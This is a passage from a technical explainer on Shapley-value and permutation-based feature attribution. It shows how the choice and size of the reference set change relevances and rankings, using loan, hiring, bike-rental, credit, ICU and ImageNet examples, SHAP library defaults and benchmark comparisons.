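where B is the largest size an output can have, and M limits how fast the conditional distribution changes with the features in S. M is zero for independent features and can be large when one feature is nearly a combination of the others, which is also when marginal replacement produces the least realistic inputs. These are upper limits, so conditional relevances need not be less stable in every case. The proofs also assume that the analyst knows the conditional distribution exactly. For estimated distributions, *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* notes that two software packages for conditional importance, shapr and xplainfi, do not provide confidence intervals with established guarantees.

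## Why do relevances change with the reference set?

Limiting replacements to plausible combinations leaves open whose values they should be. In a linear model, the choice of reference set affects a relevance only through the feature's mean. With wⱼ for the coefficient of feature j and xⱼ for its value in the input, the formula given earlier for Shapley values reads

relevanceⱼ = wⱼ × (xⱼ − mean of feature j in the reference set)

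Replacing one feature at a time gives the same number.

Applicant B from the earlier tables earns 50, owes 10 and has a score of 0.6. The table compares B with zeros, with all of a lender's applicants and with only those the lender approved.

| Reference | Mean income | Mean debt | Mean score | Relevance of income | Relevance of debt | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | +0.50 | −0.20 | +0.30 |
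| All applicants | 40 | 20 | 0.3 | +0.10 | +0.20 | +0.30 |
| Approved applicants | 70 | 5 | 0.9 | −0.20 | −0.10 | −0.30 |

The model and the applicant are the same in every row, but the relevance of income goes from +0.50 to −0.20. The signs are consistent, because B earns more than the average applicant but less than the average approved one. The relevances in the first two rows have the same sum, but debt counts against B in one row and in B's favour in the other.

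Changing the reference set from all applicants to approved applicants lowers the relevance of income by 0.30 for everybody, since only the mean in the formula changes. Ranking applicants by the relevance of their income therefore gives the same order for any reference set. However, the ranking of features for one applicant can change. For B, debt has a larger relevance than income against all applicants, but a smaller one (ignoring sign) against approved applicants.

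In nonlinear models, two reference sets with the same mean can give different relevances. Under the earlier rule that outputs 1 for incomes of 60 or more, income has a relevance of 2/3 for an applicant who earns 60 when the reference incomes are 30, 50 and 70, but a relevance of 1 when they are 45, 50 and 55.

### Permutation importance and the spread of a feature

Permutation importance takes replacement values from the same dataset it evaluates. In a linear model, the importance of income therefore depends on how far apart the incomes are, and adding 20 to everyone's income would not change it if the model still fit equally well.

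Suppose the loan model predicts the outcomes without error, so that the least-squares formula given earlier applies. For incomes of 30, 50 and 70, the average rise in total squared error is 0.16. For incomes of 45, 50 and 55, the squared deviations from the mean add up to 50 instead of 800, and the rise is 0.01. Income is 16 times as important in the first group, although the model adds 0.01 per thousand in both groups. If everyone earned 50, shuffling would change nothing, so the importance would be zero.

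This can mislead a lender that tests its model only on the loans it has granted. If the lender approves mostly people with high incomes, incomes vary less in the test data than among all applicants. Income then looks less important, partly because the lender relied on it heavily when choosing whom to approve.

With a separate reference set, the means matter again. If we pair every explained input with every reference input, the average squared change in a linear model's output is

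wⱼ² × [ variance in the explained inputs + variance in the reference set + (difference between the two means)² ]

When the two sets are the same, the last term is zero and the variances are equal, which gives the factor of 2 in the earlier formula. If instead every reference applicant earns 40 and the explained applicants earn 30, 50 and 70, the reference variance is zero, but the expression still equals 0.0001 × (267 + 0 + 100) = 0.037. A feature that is constant in a separate reference set therefore gets zero relevance only for inputs that share that constant value.

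### An average over single comparisons

For models of any kind, Merrick and Taly prove that the Shapley values against a reference set are the average of the Shapley values against each of its members:

φᵢ(x, reference set) = (1/K) Σₖ φᵢ(x, rₖ)

For each set S of features, v(S) is an average of the model's outputs over the K reference inputs. The Shapley formula multiplies differences between these averages by fixed weights and adds them up. Averaging before or after a weighted sum gives the same result, so we can compute the Shapley values for each reference input and then average them. If some reference inputs count more than others, the result is a weighted average.

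Two analysts with different reference sets therefore average the same kind of one-to-one comparison over different people. Conditional replacement doesn't split into such comparisons, because the inputs that match x on S change with S.

Merrick and Taly's hiring model shows how the weights work. It outputs 1 for men who are good lifters and 0 for everyone else. We write each applicant as (male, lifter), with 1 for yes and 0 for no. In their example population, 10 percent of applicants are (0, 0), 40 percent are (1, 0), 50 percent are (1, 1), and none are (0, 1). We want to explain the model's output for a (1, 1) applicant.

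| Reference input | Share | Its output | Relevance of "male" | Relevance of "lifter" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The first row is the comparison worked out earlier, where the two features share the credit. In the second row, both people are men, so lifting explains the whole difference. In the third, the two people are identical, so there is nothing to explain. The averages are 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for "male" and 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.45 for "lifter". They add up to 0.5, which is the applicant's output of 1 minus the average output of 0.5.

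The model requires both features, but "lifter" gets nine times the relevance because half of the reference applicants are poor lifters and only a tenth are women. If the 40 percent were women who lift well instead of men who lift poorly, the two relevances would swap. The model rejects every woman, so the relevance of 0.05 does not mean that it hardly considers sex.

Replacing one feature at a time gives different numbers. If we replace our applicant's sex with values from the reference set, he is still a man 90 percent of the time, so the average output is 0.9 and "male" gets 0.1. If we replace his lifting ability instead, the average output is 0.5 and "lifter" gets 0.5. These sum to 0.6, but the difference to explain is 0.5. The extra 0.1 comes from the (0, 0) reference applicants, because each feature gets credit for the entire difference between them and our applicant.

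Relevances also depend on how features combine within the reference set. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give an example with the model x₁ × x₂, which has the same outputs as the hiring model. Suppose half the reference inputs are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1). From the table above, each feature of the input (1, 1) gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If all four combinations are equally common instead, x₁ gets all the credit relative to (0, 1) and x₂ gets it all relative to (1, 0), so each feature gets 0.25 × (0.5 + 1) = 0.375. Each feature equals 1 in half the inputs of both sets, so methods that draw each feature's values separately would turn the first set into the second and raise the total to explain from 0.5 to 0.75.

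### Can the axioms decide?

The standard uniqueness theorem for the Shapley value cannot settle which reference set to use, because it takes v(S) as given.

Sundararajan and Najmi prove a uniqueness theorem about the model itself. They study what they call Baseline Shapley, which is the Shapley value against a single reference input. Apart from technical conditions, it is the only method with these five properties:

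- A feature that the model ignores gets zero.
- The relevances for a sum of two models are the sums of the relevances for each.
- Two features that the model treats alike get equal relevances if they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline.
- If the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature's value in the input never lowers its relevance.
- Changing a feature's units or zero point doesn't change its relevance.

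This theorem takes a model, an input to explain and a baseline. It holds for every baseline, so it gives no basis for choosing one over another.

The last property holds only if the analyst converts the baseline too. Zero degrees Celsius is 32 degrees Fahrenheit, so an analyst who sets the baseline to "zero" in both units makes two different comparisons. With real reference inputs, converting the entire dataset also converts the references, so the comparison stays the same.

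Sundararajan and Najmi also find that the rules for ignored features, sums and rising outputs still hold when relevances are averaged over many baselines. The rule for equal treatment holds only if the reference set is symmetric in the two features. The hiring population is not symmetric, because men are much more common in it than good lifters. Two features that the model treats identically can therefore get relevances of 0.05 and 0.45.

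Sundararajan and Najmi suggest using the baseline to represent the context of the explanation. For someone who has been refused a loan, it may help most to hear about things they can change, such as getting a high school diploma. If the baseline has the same age as the applicant, age gets a relevance of zero and the whole difference is attributed to the other features. However, somebody has to choose the baseline, and everyone who reads the relevances has to keep that choice in mind. When no single baseline is clearly better than the others, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest averaging over a distribution instead.

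In their survey, Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they treat the reference as one of the choices that define what a relevance means.

### Why this output rather than those?

Merrick and Taly propose reading relevances as contrastive explanations, which account for an outcome by comparing it with a different outcome. They draw on research in cognitive psychology, which suggests that people explain a surprising event by contrasting it with what normally happens. Their example is software that gives a student's work a B+. The student probably wants to know why it didn't get an A−, so comparing it with work that did is more useful than comparing it with the whole class.

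The hiring model gives a different answer to each of these questions:

- Why did the company hire him and not the women who applied? All the women are (0, 0), so "male" and "lifter" each get 0.5.
- Why did it hire him and not the other men it rejected? They are all (1, 0), so "male" gets 0 and "lifter" gets 1.
- Why did it hire him and not the rejected applicants in general? A fifth of these are (0, 0) and the rest are (1, 0), so "male" gets 0.1 and "lifter" gets 0.9.

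The last pair of relevances is exactly double the pair computed against the full population, because half of that population is identical to him and adds nothing to the sum but still counts in the average.

Merrick and Taly tried this on a model of Lending Club loans. They chose a high-income borrower whose rejection seemed counterintuitive. The model predicted a default risk of 0.28 for this borrower. They compared the borrower first with all applicants and then only with those the model would accept.

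| Reference set | Average risk | Recently opened accounts | Address | Debt-to-income ratio | Credit score | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Accepted applicants | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The number of recently opened accounts ranks first in both rows, so the main reason for the rejection stays the same. But three features that appear to play no part when the borrower is compared with all applicants account for about a third of the total when the comparison is with accepted applicants. We would expect some increase, because the gap to explain grows from 0.14 to 0.23. Most of the growth went to those three features, while the two that already had some relevance gained only 0.01 each. This is only one borrower, so we can't tell from this example how often the choice of comparison matters in practice.

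### Opposite effects that cancel

An average can be close to zero even when the individual comparisons are large, as it was for B's income over the six shuffles.

Merrick and Taly found a stronger case in a model of hourly bike rentals. The model predicted 210 rentals for 9 p.m. on a day in May, compared with an average prediction of 151. Averaged over the data, the hour of the day had a relevance of 3 rentals and temperature had a relevance of 47. But in over 60 percent of the individual comparisons, the hour had the largest relevance of the five features in absolute value.

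To see the differences lost in averaging, they computed the relevances against individual reference hours. They then grouped hours with similar relevances using a standard clustering method, with the number of groups set to five.

| Share of reference hours | Average prediction | Relevance of the hour | Relevance of temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32.5% | 131 | +31 | 38 |
| 27.6% | 28 | +140 | 32 |
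| 16.5% | 128 | −57 | 107 |
| 12.9% | 309 | −86 | 14 |
| 10.5% | 375 | −247 | 58 |
| All hours | 151 | +3 | 47 |

The group with 28 predicted rentals probably consists mostly of night hours, and the group with 375 mostly of rush hours. 9 p.m. is busy compared with the first group and quiet compared with the second. The overall figure of 3 is correct as an average, but it does not mean that the model barely uses the hour. The hour would have a large positive relevance if the reference set contained more night hours, and a large negative one if it contained more rush hours.

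Reference inputs that resemble the explained input can also hide an effect by diluting it. Merrick and Taly's third model estimates whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year, and they explained its low prediction for a highly educated person. A group with similarly low predictions made up 55 percent of the reference people. Against this group, every feature's relevance was between −0.01 and 0.02. Education had a relevance of −0.47 against one small group and +0.08 against a larger one, but its average across all reference people was −0.01.

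For the same person, drawing reference values uniformly from each feature's range gave capital gains a relevance of −0.79, compared with −0.03 when the reference values came from real people. More than 90 percent of the people in the data have no capital gains, including this person. Uniform draws almost always assign some capital gains, so this person was compared with a population almost entirely of investors.

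### One declined applicant, two groups of approved ones

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured how often the choice of reference set changes the top-ranked feature. They simulated credit records and trained a model made of many small decision trees to predict default. They sorted the fields into six groups, including delinquency (late payments), revolving credit (such as credit cards) and file age (how long the person has had credit). They then computed Shapley values for whole groups, so that a card balance always came with its own credit limit.

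The model declined the riskiest 20 percent of applicants. Sudjianto and Burakov explained 400 declined applicants in each of five simulated datasets, comparing each applicant with 50 people from a pool of more than 2,000 who had narrowly passed. One method drew the 50 at random. The other took the 50 people in the pool whom the model's trees most often sorted into the same leaves as the declined applicant, which favours people with similar records.

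Switching from the random group to the similar one changed the top-ranked feature group for 32 percent of declined applicants. The median rank correlation between the two sets of relevances was 0.67, where 1 would mean the same order. When Sudjianto and Burakov instead kept the random groups and replaced the trained model with the formula that had generated the defaults, the top-ranked feature group changed for only about 7 percent of applicants. In this simulation, the choice of reference people changed the top-ranked feature group far more often than the model's errors did.

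The paper describes one applicant in detail. The relevances are in log odds of default (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of no default), so a positive number means the feature counted against the applicant.

| | Applicant | Random group | Similar group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of revolving limit in use | 53% | 53% on average | 27% on average |
| At least one account 30 or more days late | yes | 54% of people | 100% of people |
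| Relevance of delinquency | | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Relevance of revolving credit | | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Relevance of file age | | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| Sum over all six groups | | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The total to explain is almost the same in both columns, but the main reason for the decline changes from late payments to revolving credit. The averages in the first two rows suggest why. The applicant uses the same share of available credit as the random group, so revolving credit explains almost none of the gap. Everyone in the similar group has also paid late, so late payments explain less, but they use about half as much of their available credit as the applicant does, so revolving credit explains more.

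Sudjianto and Burakov chose this applicant because the change was especially large, so most changes are smaller. The 32 percent figure also comes from simulated records, and some of it may be due to chance, since a second random group of 50 would probably have changed a few of the top reasons too.

This result matters legally in the United States, where Regulation B requires lenders to give applicants the reasons for declining credit or tell them that they can ask for the reasons. According to Sudjianto and Burakov, the official interpretations describe several ways to select the reasons, including comparing the applicant with applicants at or slightly above the passing score, or with all applicants. Two lenders with identical models could use different methods and give the same person different main reasons.

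### When the choice makes little difference

Lee and colleagues, who developed RelShap, argue that the choice of reference data has a negligible effect in their setting. They compare a reference set of training rows with one that contains the full dataset, and assume that both follow the same distribution. They are right under that assumption. In a linear model, for example, two reference sets with the same means give the same relevances. Their argument does not cover a choice between all applicants and approved ones, because approved applicants differ systematically from the full pool.

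A larger sample doesn't remove such a difference. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains that different background distributions define different target Shapley values. Relevances computed from repeated random samples of one population scatter around a single value, and the scatter shrinks as the samples get larger. For applicant B's income, that value is +0.10 if the samples come from all applicants and −0.20 if they come from approved applicants, however many people the analyst includes.

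This dependence can also be abused. Lee and colleagues cite *Fool SHAP* (Laberge et al., 2022) as evidence that manipulated background data can substantially distort SHAP values. The company with the hiring model could do this by giving an auditor a reference set of only men. "Male" would then get a relevance of zero for every man it hired. The auditor could still detect the bias by explaining the rejection of a woman who lifts well, because her sex would get a relevance of −0.5 against a man who lifts poorly and −1 against one who lifts well.

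## How much do relevances vary when the reference set is drawn again?

Applicant B's income has a relevance of +0.10 when B is compared with all of the lender's applicants. Comparing B with 100 applicants picked at random might give +0.08, and another random 100 might give +0.13. This variation is sampling error, which shrinks as the reference set grows, unlike the difference between comparing B with all applicants and comparing B with approved ones.

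The relevance is an average of comparisons with single reference inputs, so the usual formula for the error of an average applies:

standard error = s / √K

Here K is the number of reference inputs, and s is the standard deviation of the relevances when each is computed against a single reference input. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value for the whole population. If applicants' incomes have a standard deviation of 20, s is 0.01 × 20 = 0.20.

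| Reference inputs (K) | Standard error | Range of about 95% of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | −0.29 to 0.49 |
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.02 to 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.06 to 0.14 |
| 400 | 0.01 | 0.08 to 0.12 |
| 1,600 | 0.005 | 0.09 to 0.11 |

Halving the error takes four times as many reference inputs. The first row also applies to Captum's default, a single shuffle, where the typical error is twice B's relevance.

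The formula assumes independent draws from a large population. If the analyst picks K rows without replacement from a dataset of N rows, the error relative to the full dataset is the formula's value multiplied by about √(1 − K/N), which is zero when K = N. The full dataset is usually a sample too, so its relevances still typically differ from the population's by about s/√N.

### Confidence intervals

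An analyst can estimate s from the same calculation that produces the relevance. Merrick and Taly compute the Shapley values against each reference input separately and give each feature a 95 percent confidence interval:

mean relevance ± 1.96 × s / √K

In large samples, about 95 percent of such intervals contain the population's value. Computing the interval requires no further Shapley calculations. If the analyst draws new feature orders independently for each reference input, the interval also covers the error from sampling those orders, because s then includes variation from both the orders and the reference inputs.

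When Merrick and Taly used 100 random reference hours to explain the bike rental model's 9 p.m. prediction, the hour had a relevance of −10 rentals. The interval ran from −36 to 15, so even the sign was uncertain. With the full test set, the interval shrank to between 0.0 and 5.1.

The width of the first interval implies that s is about 130 rentals. A feature with some positive and some negative comparisons, like this one, needs far more reference inputs than a feature with the same average relevance and consistent comparisons. To estimate the hour's relevance to within 5 rentals, an analyst would need about (1.96 × 130 / 5)² ≈ 2,600 reference hours.

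These intervals can fail when a relevance depends on a rare value. Suppose 1 percent of applicants have a past bankruptcy, which lowers the score by 0.5. For an applicant without one, the feature has a relevance of 0.5 against those people and 0 against everybody else, or 0.005 on average. About 37 percent of random samples of 100 contain nobody with a bankruptcy. Every comparison in such a sample gives 0, so the interval has zero width and misses the true value of 0.005.

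### A test on intensive-care patients

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this scatter in a medical model in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*. They trained a small neural network to predict deaths in a dataset of 44,918 intensive-care admissions and set aside 13,476 patients whose predictions they would explain. For each size they tried, from 100 to 1,000, they drew 100 random reference sets from the training data and computed SHAP values against each.

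According to the formula, the variance (the square of the standard error) should fall tenfold when K rises from 100 to 1,000. In the experiment, the summed variance fell from 153 to 11 for age and from 271 to 24 for systolic blood pressure. Across all 21 variables, the reduction ranged from fivefold for heart rate to 23-fold for sodium, with a median of 13-fold.

Rankings were less stable than these figures might suggest. Yuan and colleagues ranked the variables by their total absolute SHAP values over all explained patients and split each ranking into quarters. For each quarter, they divided the number of variables that both of two rankings placed there by the number that either placed there. The average over the four quarters was 0.87 with 100 reference patients and 0.92 with 1,000. A stricter score, based on whether the same variables directly follow each other, rose from 0.43 to 0.64,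 where 1 means identical orders.

Summing the relevances over thousands of patients did not remove the instability, because each run compared all of them with the same reference patients. If the reference patients happened to be older than average, the relevance of age shifted for every patient.

The top and bottom quarters were more stable than the middle ones. With 100 reference patients, the first score was 0.90 for the top quarter, 0.79 and 0.83 for the middle two, and 0.95 for the bottom. One likely reason is that a variable can leave a middle quarter in two directions. The experiment used only one dataset and one model, so the size of these effects may differ elsewhere.

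### Why features with close relevances change places

Suppose two features have true relevances of 0.12 and 0.10, each with s = 0.20, and their errors are independent. With 100 reference inputs, each estimate has a standard error of 0.02, and the difference between them has a standard error of √2 × 0.02 = 0.028, which is larger than the true gap of 0.02. The weaker feature ranks higher in about 24 percent of draws, and two analysts with separate reference sets disagree about the order about 36 percent of the time.

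If the true gap between two features' relevances is 0.02, rankings from two separately drawn sets of 1,600 reference inputs would disagree less than 1 percent of the time. If the gap were 0.002, they would still disagree almost half the time. No fixed number of reference inputs is therefore enough to make every ranking stable.

The errors are rarely independent, because both relevances come from the same reference inputs. In the loan model, a sample with unusually high incomes lowers the relevance of income. If people with high incomes also have more debt, the same sample raises the relevance of debt, and the two features swap ranks more often. To account for this, an analyst can compute the difference between the two relevances for each reference input and use the standard deviation of those differences as s.

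### Five draws on four datasets

Hwang and colleagues studied how often this happens with a typical reference set, in a paper that first appeared in January 2026 and has since been revised. They used four tabular datasets and five types of model: decision trees, random forests, XGBoost (which also combines many trees), a standard neural network and FT-Transformer, a neural network designed for tables. They kept each trained model fixed, drew 100 reference inputs five times, and compared the five resulting sets of SHAP values for each input, which gave ten pairs to compare.

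They measured the disagreement within each pair in three ways:

- The straight-line distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between the two sets of relevances.
- The top-three distance is 1 minus the number of features that both top-three lists contain, divided by the number that either contains. If one feature changes, the lists share two of four features and the distance is 0.5.
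- Rank-biased overlap compares the first feature, the first two, the first three and so on, with more weight on the top of the list.

The researchers generated random relevances and rankings to set the thresholds above which distances count as large. For every dataset and model, the straight-line distance exceeded its threshold in 0 percent of pairs, after rounding. But that threshold comes from randomly dividing a total relevance of 0.4 among the features, with the same total for every input. For an input with much smaller relevances, the distance could stay below the threshold even if the ranking changed completely.

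The rankings changed. The table gives results for FT-Transformer with Kernel SHAP. "Random" means the researchers drew the reference inputs at random. "Compressed" means they used "compress then explain" (CTE), which selects a more representative sample.

| Dataset | Rows | Features | Different top three, random | Different top feature, random | Different top feature, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
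| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% | 4.9% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% | 7.3% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | not reported | not reported |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% | 32.0% |

On German Credit and Diabetes, most changes in feature rank were below first place. The feature with the largest average relevance over the five runs came first in about 96 to 97 percent of individual runs. On Give Me Some Credit, it came first in only 70 percent of runs with random sampling and 80 percent with compressed sampling. For 68 percent of the people in that test set, the top feature was not the same in all five random draws.

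Relevances can vary more for an individual case than they do on average. FT-Transformer gave one German Credit applicant a 94 percent probability of being a bad risk. Over five runs, the relevance of the amount borrowed ranged from 0.018 to 0.088, and its rank ranged from first to sixth. No feature ranked in the top three in more than three runs, whereas the median applicant in that dataset had three features that did so in at least four.

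As this applicant shows, a confident prediction can have an unstable explanation. Disagreement was generally greater for predictions between 0.4 and 0.6 than for those above 0.9 or below 0.1. But on Give Me Some Credit, several types of model showed more disagreement for the confident predictions. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the relevances for these predictions may be so small and close together that slight changes reorder them.

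They also retrained the models with different random seeds while keeping the explainer's settings fixed. On the two small datasets, retraining generally changed the explanations more than new reference draws did, but on the two large ones, new draws mattered more. A lender with tens of thousands of records may therefore get more stable explanations by drawing more reference inputs than by stabilizing the training.

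### Is the reference set the only cause?

Hwang and colleagues do not attribute all of the disagreement to the reference inputs, because their study does not separate their effect from other randomness in the estimator. Kernel SHAP evaluated at most 1,024 subsets of features per explanation, which covers every subset for ten features or fewer but not the 65,536 subsets of German Credit's 16 features. For German Credit, the choice of subsets could therefore also differ from run to run, and the software's seed setting did not control it.

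Using all the training data as the reference set keeps the reference inputs the same in every run, which helps separate the causes of disagreement. On Diabetes, where Kernel SHAP evaluates every subset, the disagreement fell to zero after rounding. On German Credit, the top three still differed in about 9 to 13 percent of pairs for the two neural networks, which can be explained by the choice of subsets but not by reference sampling.

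Give Me Some Credit has ten features, so Kernel SHAP evaluates every subset there too, and the reference inputs are the most likely cause of the dataset's high figures. An appendix reports results for larger reference sets. For FT-Transformer with random sampling, the share of pairs with different top-three features fell from 49 percent with 100 reference inputs to 19 percent with 1,600. That is about two fifths of the original share, whereas the standard error falls to a quarter over the same range. In other configurations, the share did not fall at every step.

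In the appendix's dataset of heart rhythm disorders, which has 278 features, the top three features differed in 78 to 84 percent of pairs, although subset sampling again contributes an unknown share. On Diabetes, the top feature still differed in 5 to 6 percent of pairs of repeated runs with a conditional estimator, compared with 7 to 9 percent with marginal replacement.

### Why k-means summaries are stable but can be wrong

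An analyst can summarize the data with k-means instead of sampling it. K-means is a clustering method that sorts the inputs into K groups and represents each group by its average. Repeated runs find nearly the same groups, so the relevances hardly change. But unless the model is linear, replacing a group with its average can change the result, as using the mean income as a baseline did earlier.

Suppose the full reference set has incomes of 20, 25, 30, 50, 58 and 66, and the model outputs 1 for incomes of 60 or more and 0 otherwise. For an applicant who earns 60, the relevance of income is 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. K-means with two groups always splits the set into {20, 25, 30} and {50, 58, 66}, with averages of 25 and 58. The model outputs 0 for both averages, so the relevance is 1 in every run. If two incomes are drawn at random instead, the relevance is 1 in two thirds of draws and 0.5 in the rest,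 which averages to the correct 0.83.

Hwang and colleagues found such a difference on Give Me Some Credit when they compared each method with the full training set as reference. Across the five types of model, the mean straight-line distance was 0.026 to 0.051 for k-means and 0.006 to 0.010 for random sampling. The top three features under k-means differed from those under the full set in 78 to 90 percent of comparisons. For the decision tree, they differed in 89 percent of comparisons under k-means, 16 percent under CTE and 6 percent under random sampling.

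The decision tree results are the most reliable of these. For some neural networks, the relevances and the average output added up to different totals in the sampled and full-reference runs, so something other than the reference set may have changed. The averages also depend on the software. Kernel SHAP weights each group by its size, but SHAP's permutation explainer counts all groups equally, which distorts the averages if some groups are much larger than others.

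### Compress then explain

*Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) proposes CTE to get a more accurate result from the same number of reference inputs. CTE selects real rows from the dataset with an algorithm called kernel thinning, then passes them to an ordinary attribution method.

Kernel thinning looks for a small sample with a low maximum mean discrepancy from the full dataset:

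discrepancy = max over h of | average of h over the full dataset − average of h over the sample |

Here h ranges over a large family of smooth functions of the inputs. The quantity v(S) in the Shapley formula is also an average over reference inputs, so a sample that matches the dataset on many such averages should give nearly the same relevances. Baniecki and colleagues prove that, for smoothed versions of the two datasets, the error in v(S) is at most the discrepancy times the largest size of the model's output. This is a worst-case bound, so experiments are needed to show the advantage over random sampling.

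They tested neural networks on five datasets. For each, they reduced the n available rows to √n, repeated this 33 times, and measured the error against explanations that used the full validation data or, for large datasets, a big subset of it. CTE reduced the error by 20 to 45 percent compared with random sampling and made the results about 50 percent more stable. By the square-root rule, random sampling would need 1/0.6² ≈ 2.8 times as many reference inputs to reduce the error by 40 percent. This agrees with their broader finding that CTE often needs a half to a third as many reference inputs for the same accuracy.

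On a personal computer, selecting 128 of 20,000 rows took less than a second, while explaining about 9,000 inputs using Kernel SHAP with 128 reference inputs took 30 minutes. Baniecki and colleagues also tried k-medoids, which represents each cluster by a real row. It did not consistently match the data better than random sampling, and it often gave larger errors.

More accurate relevances do not always mean more stable rankings. In the tests by Hwang and colleagues, CTE reduced disagreement about the top feature on Give Me Some Credit but slightly increased it on German Credit and Diabetes. CTE also complicates confidence intervals, because the rows it selects are not independent draws and s/√K no longer gives the standard error. An analyst can instead measure the spread of results across compressions with different seeds.

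### Defaults in the SHAP library

The current documentation for SHAP's tree explainer recommends 100 to 1,000 random reference inputs and notes that running time grows in proportion to their number. For neural networks, SHAP's documentation calls an estimate from 100 samples good and one from 1,000 very good. It gives the variance of an estimate from N samples as proportional to 1/√N, but the variance falls as 1/N and the standard error as 1/√N.

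For tabular data, SHAP's *Independent* masker, the component that supplies replacement values, uses at most 100 reference inputs by default and subsamples any larger dataset. Its documentation describes "1, 10, 100, or 1000" as normally reasonable. The *Partition* masker has the same limit. An analyst who supplies 10,000 applicants without raising the limit, *max_samples*, therefore gets the standard error for 100, which is 0.02 for B's income instead of 0.002. Because users can easily miss this, CloseChoice (2024) proposed a change to the library's code, *improve transparency concerning background samples*, that would warn them when their dataset exceeds the limit.

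## Does the method carry over to images, text and activations inside a network?

Shuffling assumes that each slot of the input has the same meaning in every input. This holds in a loan table where the second column is debt for every applicant, so one person's debt can replace another's. It usually fails in ordinary photographs, because the pixel in row 100 and column 50 may show sky in one picture and fur in the next. Similarly, the fifth word of a sentence may be a verb, a name or a negation, and a four-word sentence has no fifth word.

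The time steps in a time series may or may not line up across examples. If a utility records each household's electricity use every hour from midnight, the 6 p.m. reading is in the same slot for everyone. Heart recordings that start whenever a nurse presses a button don't line up this way. Suppose one patient's heart beats 0.3 seconds into the recording and another's at 0.5 seconds. Swapping their readings at 0.3 seconds erases the first patient's beat and gives the second patient an extra one. Cutting the recordings so that a beat always falls at the same time step aligns that beat, but later beats won't line up if the heart rates differ.

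Some images are aligned too, such as centred handwritten digits or brain scans that software has fitted to a standard brain.

When the same position holds different things in different inputs, the relevance for a single input is still a valid comparison. For a photograph, it compares the model's output on the original with its output when one position is filled with what other photographs have there. The mismatch is a bigger problem for permutation importance, because a single score for "the fifth word" would average over verbs, names and negations.

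### Patches from other photographs

Replacing a single pixel rarely changes the output much, because its neighbours carry nearly the same information. Analysts therefore group pixels into patches, also called superpixels, and replace whole patches. If a patch comes from one other photograph, its pixels fit together but may not fit the rest of the picture. For example, if we replace a dog's head with the same region of a kitchen photograph that shows a toaster, the model's score for "dog" may fall because the head is gone or because a toaster was added. Averaging over many photographs reduces the effect of any one added object, but nearly every composite still has visible seams.

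Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, measured how much such patches confuse a classifier. They used photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, replaced randomly chosen superpixels and tracked the probability of the class the model had originally predicted. A slow fall means that the model can still use what remains of the image. They compared five replacements:

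- the mean colour of the dataset
- a single colour sampled from the same image
- colours continued from the surrounding pixels by a simple inpainting algorithm
- new content from a diffusion model, a type of image generator
- the same region of a random training photograph

The probability fell most slowly with the diffusion model and steeply with training photographs. Blücher and colleagues explain that a pasted patch looks natural on its own but doesn't fit the rest of the image. It can also push the prediction towards the class the patch came from. They suggest that averaging over several photographs could help, though each added photograph requires more computation.

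How odd an image looks to a person does not reliably predict how a model will handle it. Two of the networks were ResNet50s with different training. The one trained on heavily altered images still recognized photographs confidently when flat patches of the mean colour covered much of them, but the standard version did not.

The size and shape of the patches also mattered, but less than the choice of replacement, and shape mattered least. Training photographs and flat colours disturbed the models less when the patches were large, while both kinds of inpainting worked better with small ones. Patches that follow the outlines of objects also helped with training photographs and flat colours, perhaps partly because a hole in the shape of a dog still reveals that the object was a dog.

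### Do image benchmarks agree on a winner?

Blücher and colleagues then examined the ablation tests that researchers use to compare attribution methods. They ranked five methods and a random ordering on 100 ImageNet photographs. They ran 40 versions of the test, combining the five replacements with four superpixel counts (from 25 to 5,000) and two networks. Removing the most relevant superpixels first produced 17 different rankings, and removing the least relevant first produced 23. A researcher could therefore make a favoured method rank higher by choosing a suitable version of the test.

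As a remedy, they proposed the symmetric relevance gain:

gain = average output when the least relevant go first − average output when the most relevant go first

A random ordering scores zero whichever replacement is used, because its two averages are equal. The 40 versions now produced only seven rankings, which differed only in the order of neighbouring and low-ranked methods.

They also computed Shapley values with four of the replacements and tested each set of values with all four. The table shows how far each set fell short of the set computed with the replacement used in the test.

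| Replacement used for the Shapley values | Test with mean colour | Test with training photographs | Test with one colour from the image | Test with simple inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 0 | 0.065 | 0.007 | 0.070 |
| Training photographs | 0.001 | 0 | −0.002 | 0.048 |
| One colour from the image | 0.011 | 0.061 | 0 | 0.062 |
| Simple inpainting | 0.044 | 0.072 | 0.036 | 0 |

Using the same replacement as the test gave the best result in three of the four tests. But Shapley values based on training photographs came first or second in all four, even though patches from those photographs interfere with the model's predictions. One possible reason is that a Shapley value averages over many composite images, so no single patch has much influence. The experiment used one network and 25 superpixels per image, so the pattern may not hold more widely.

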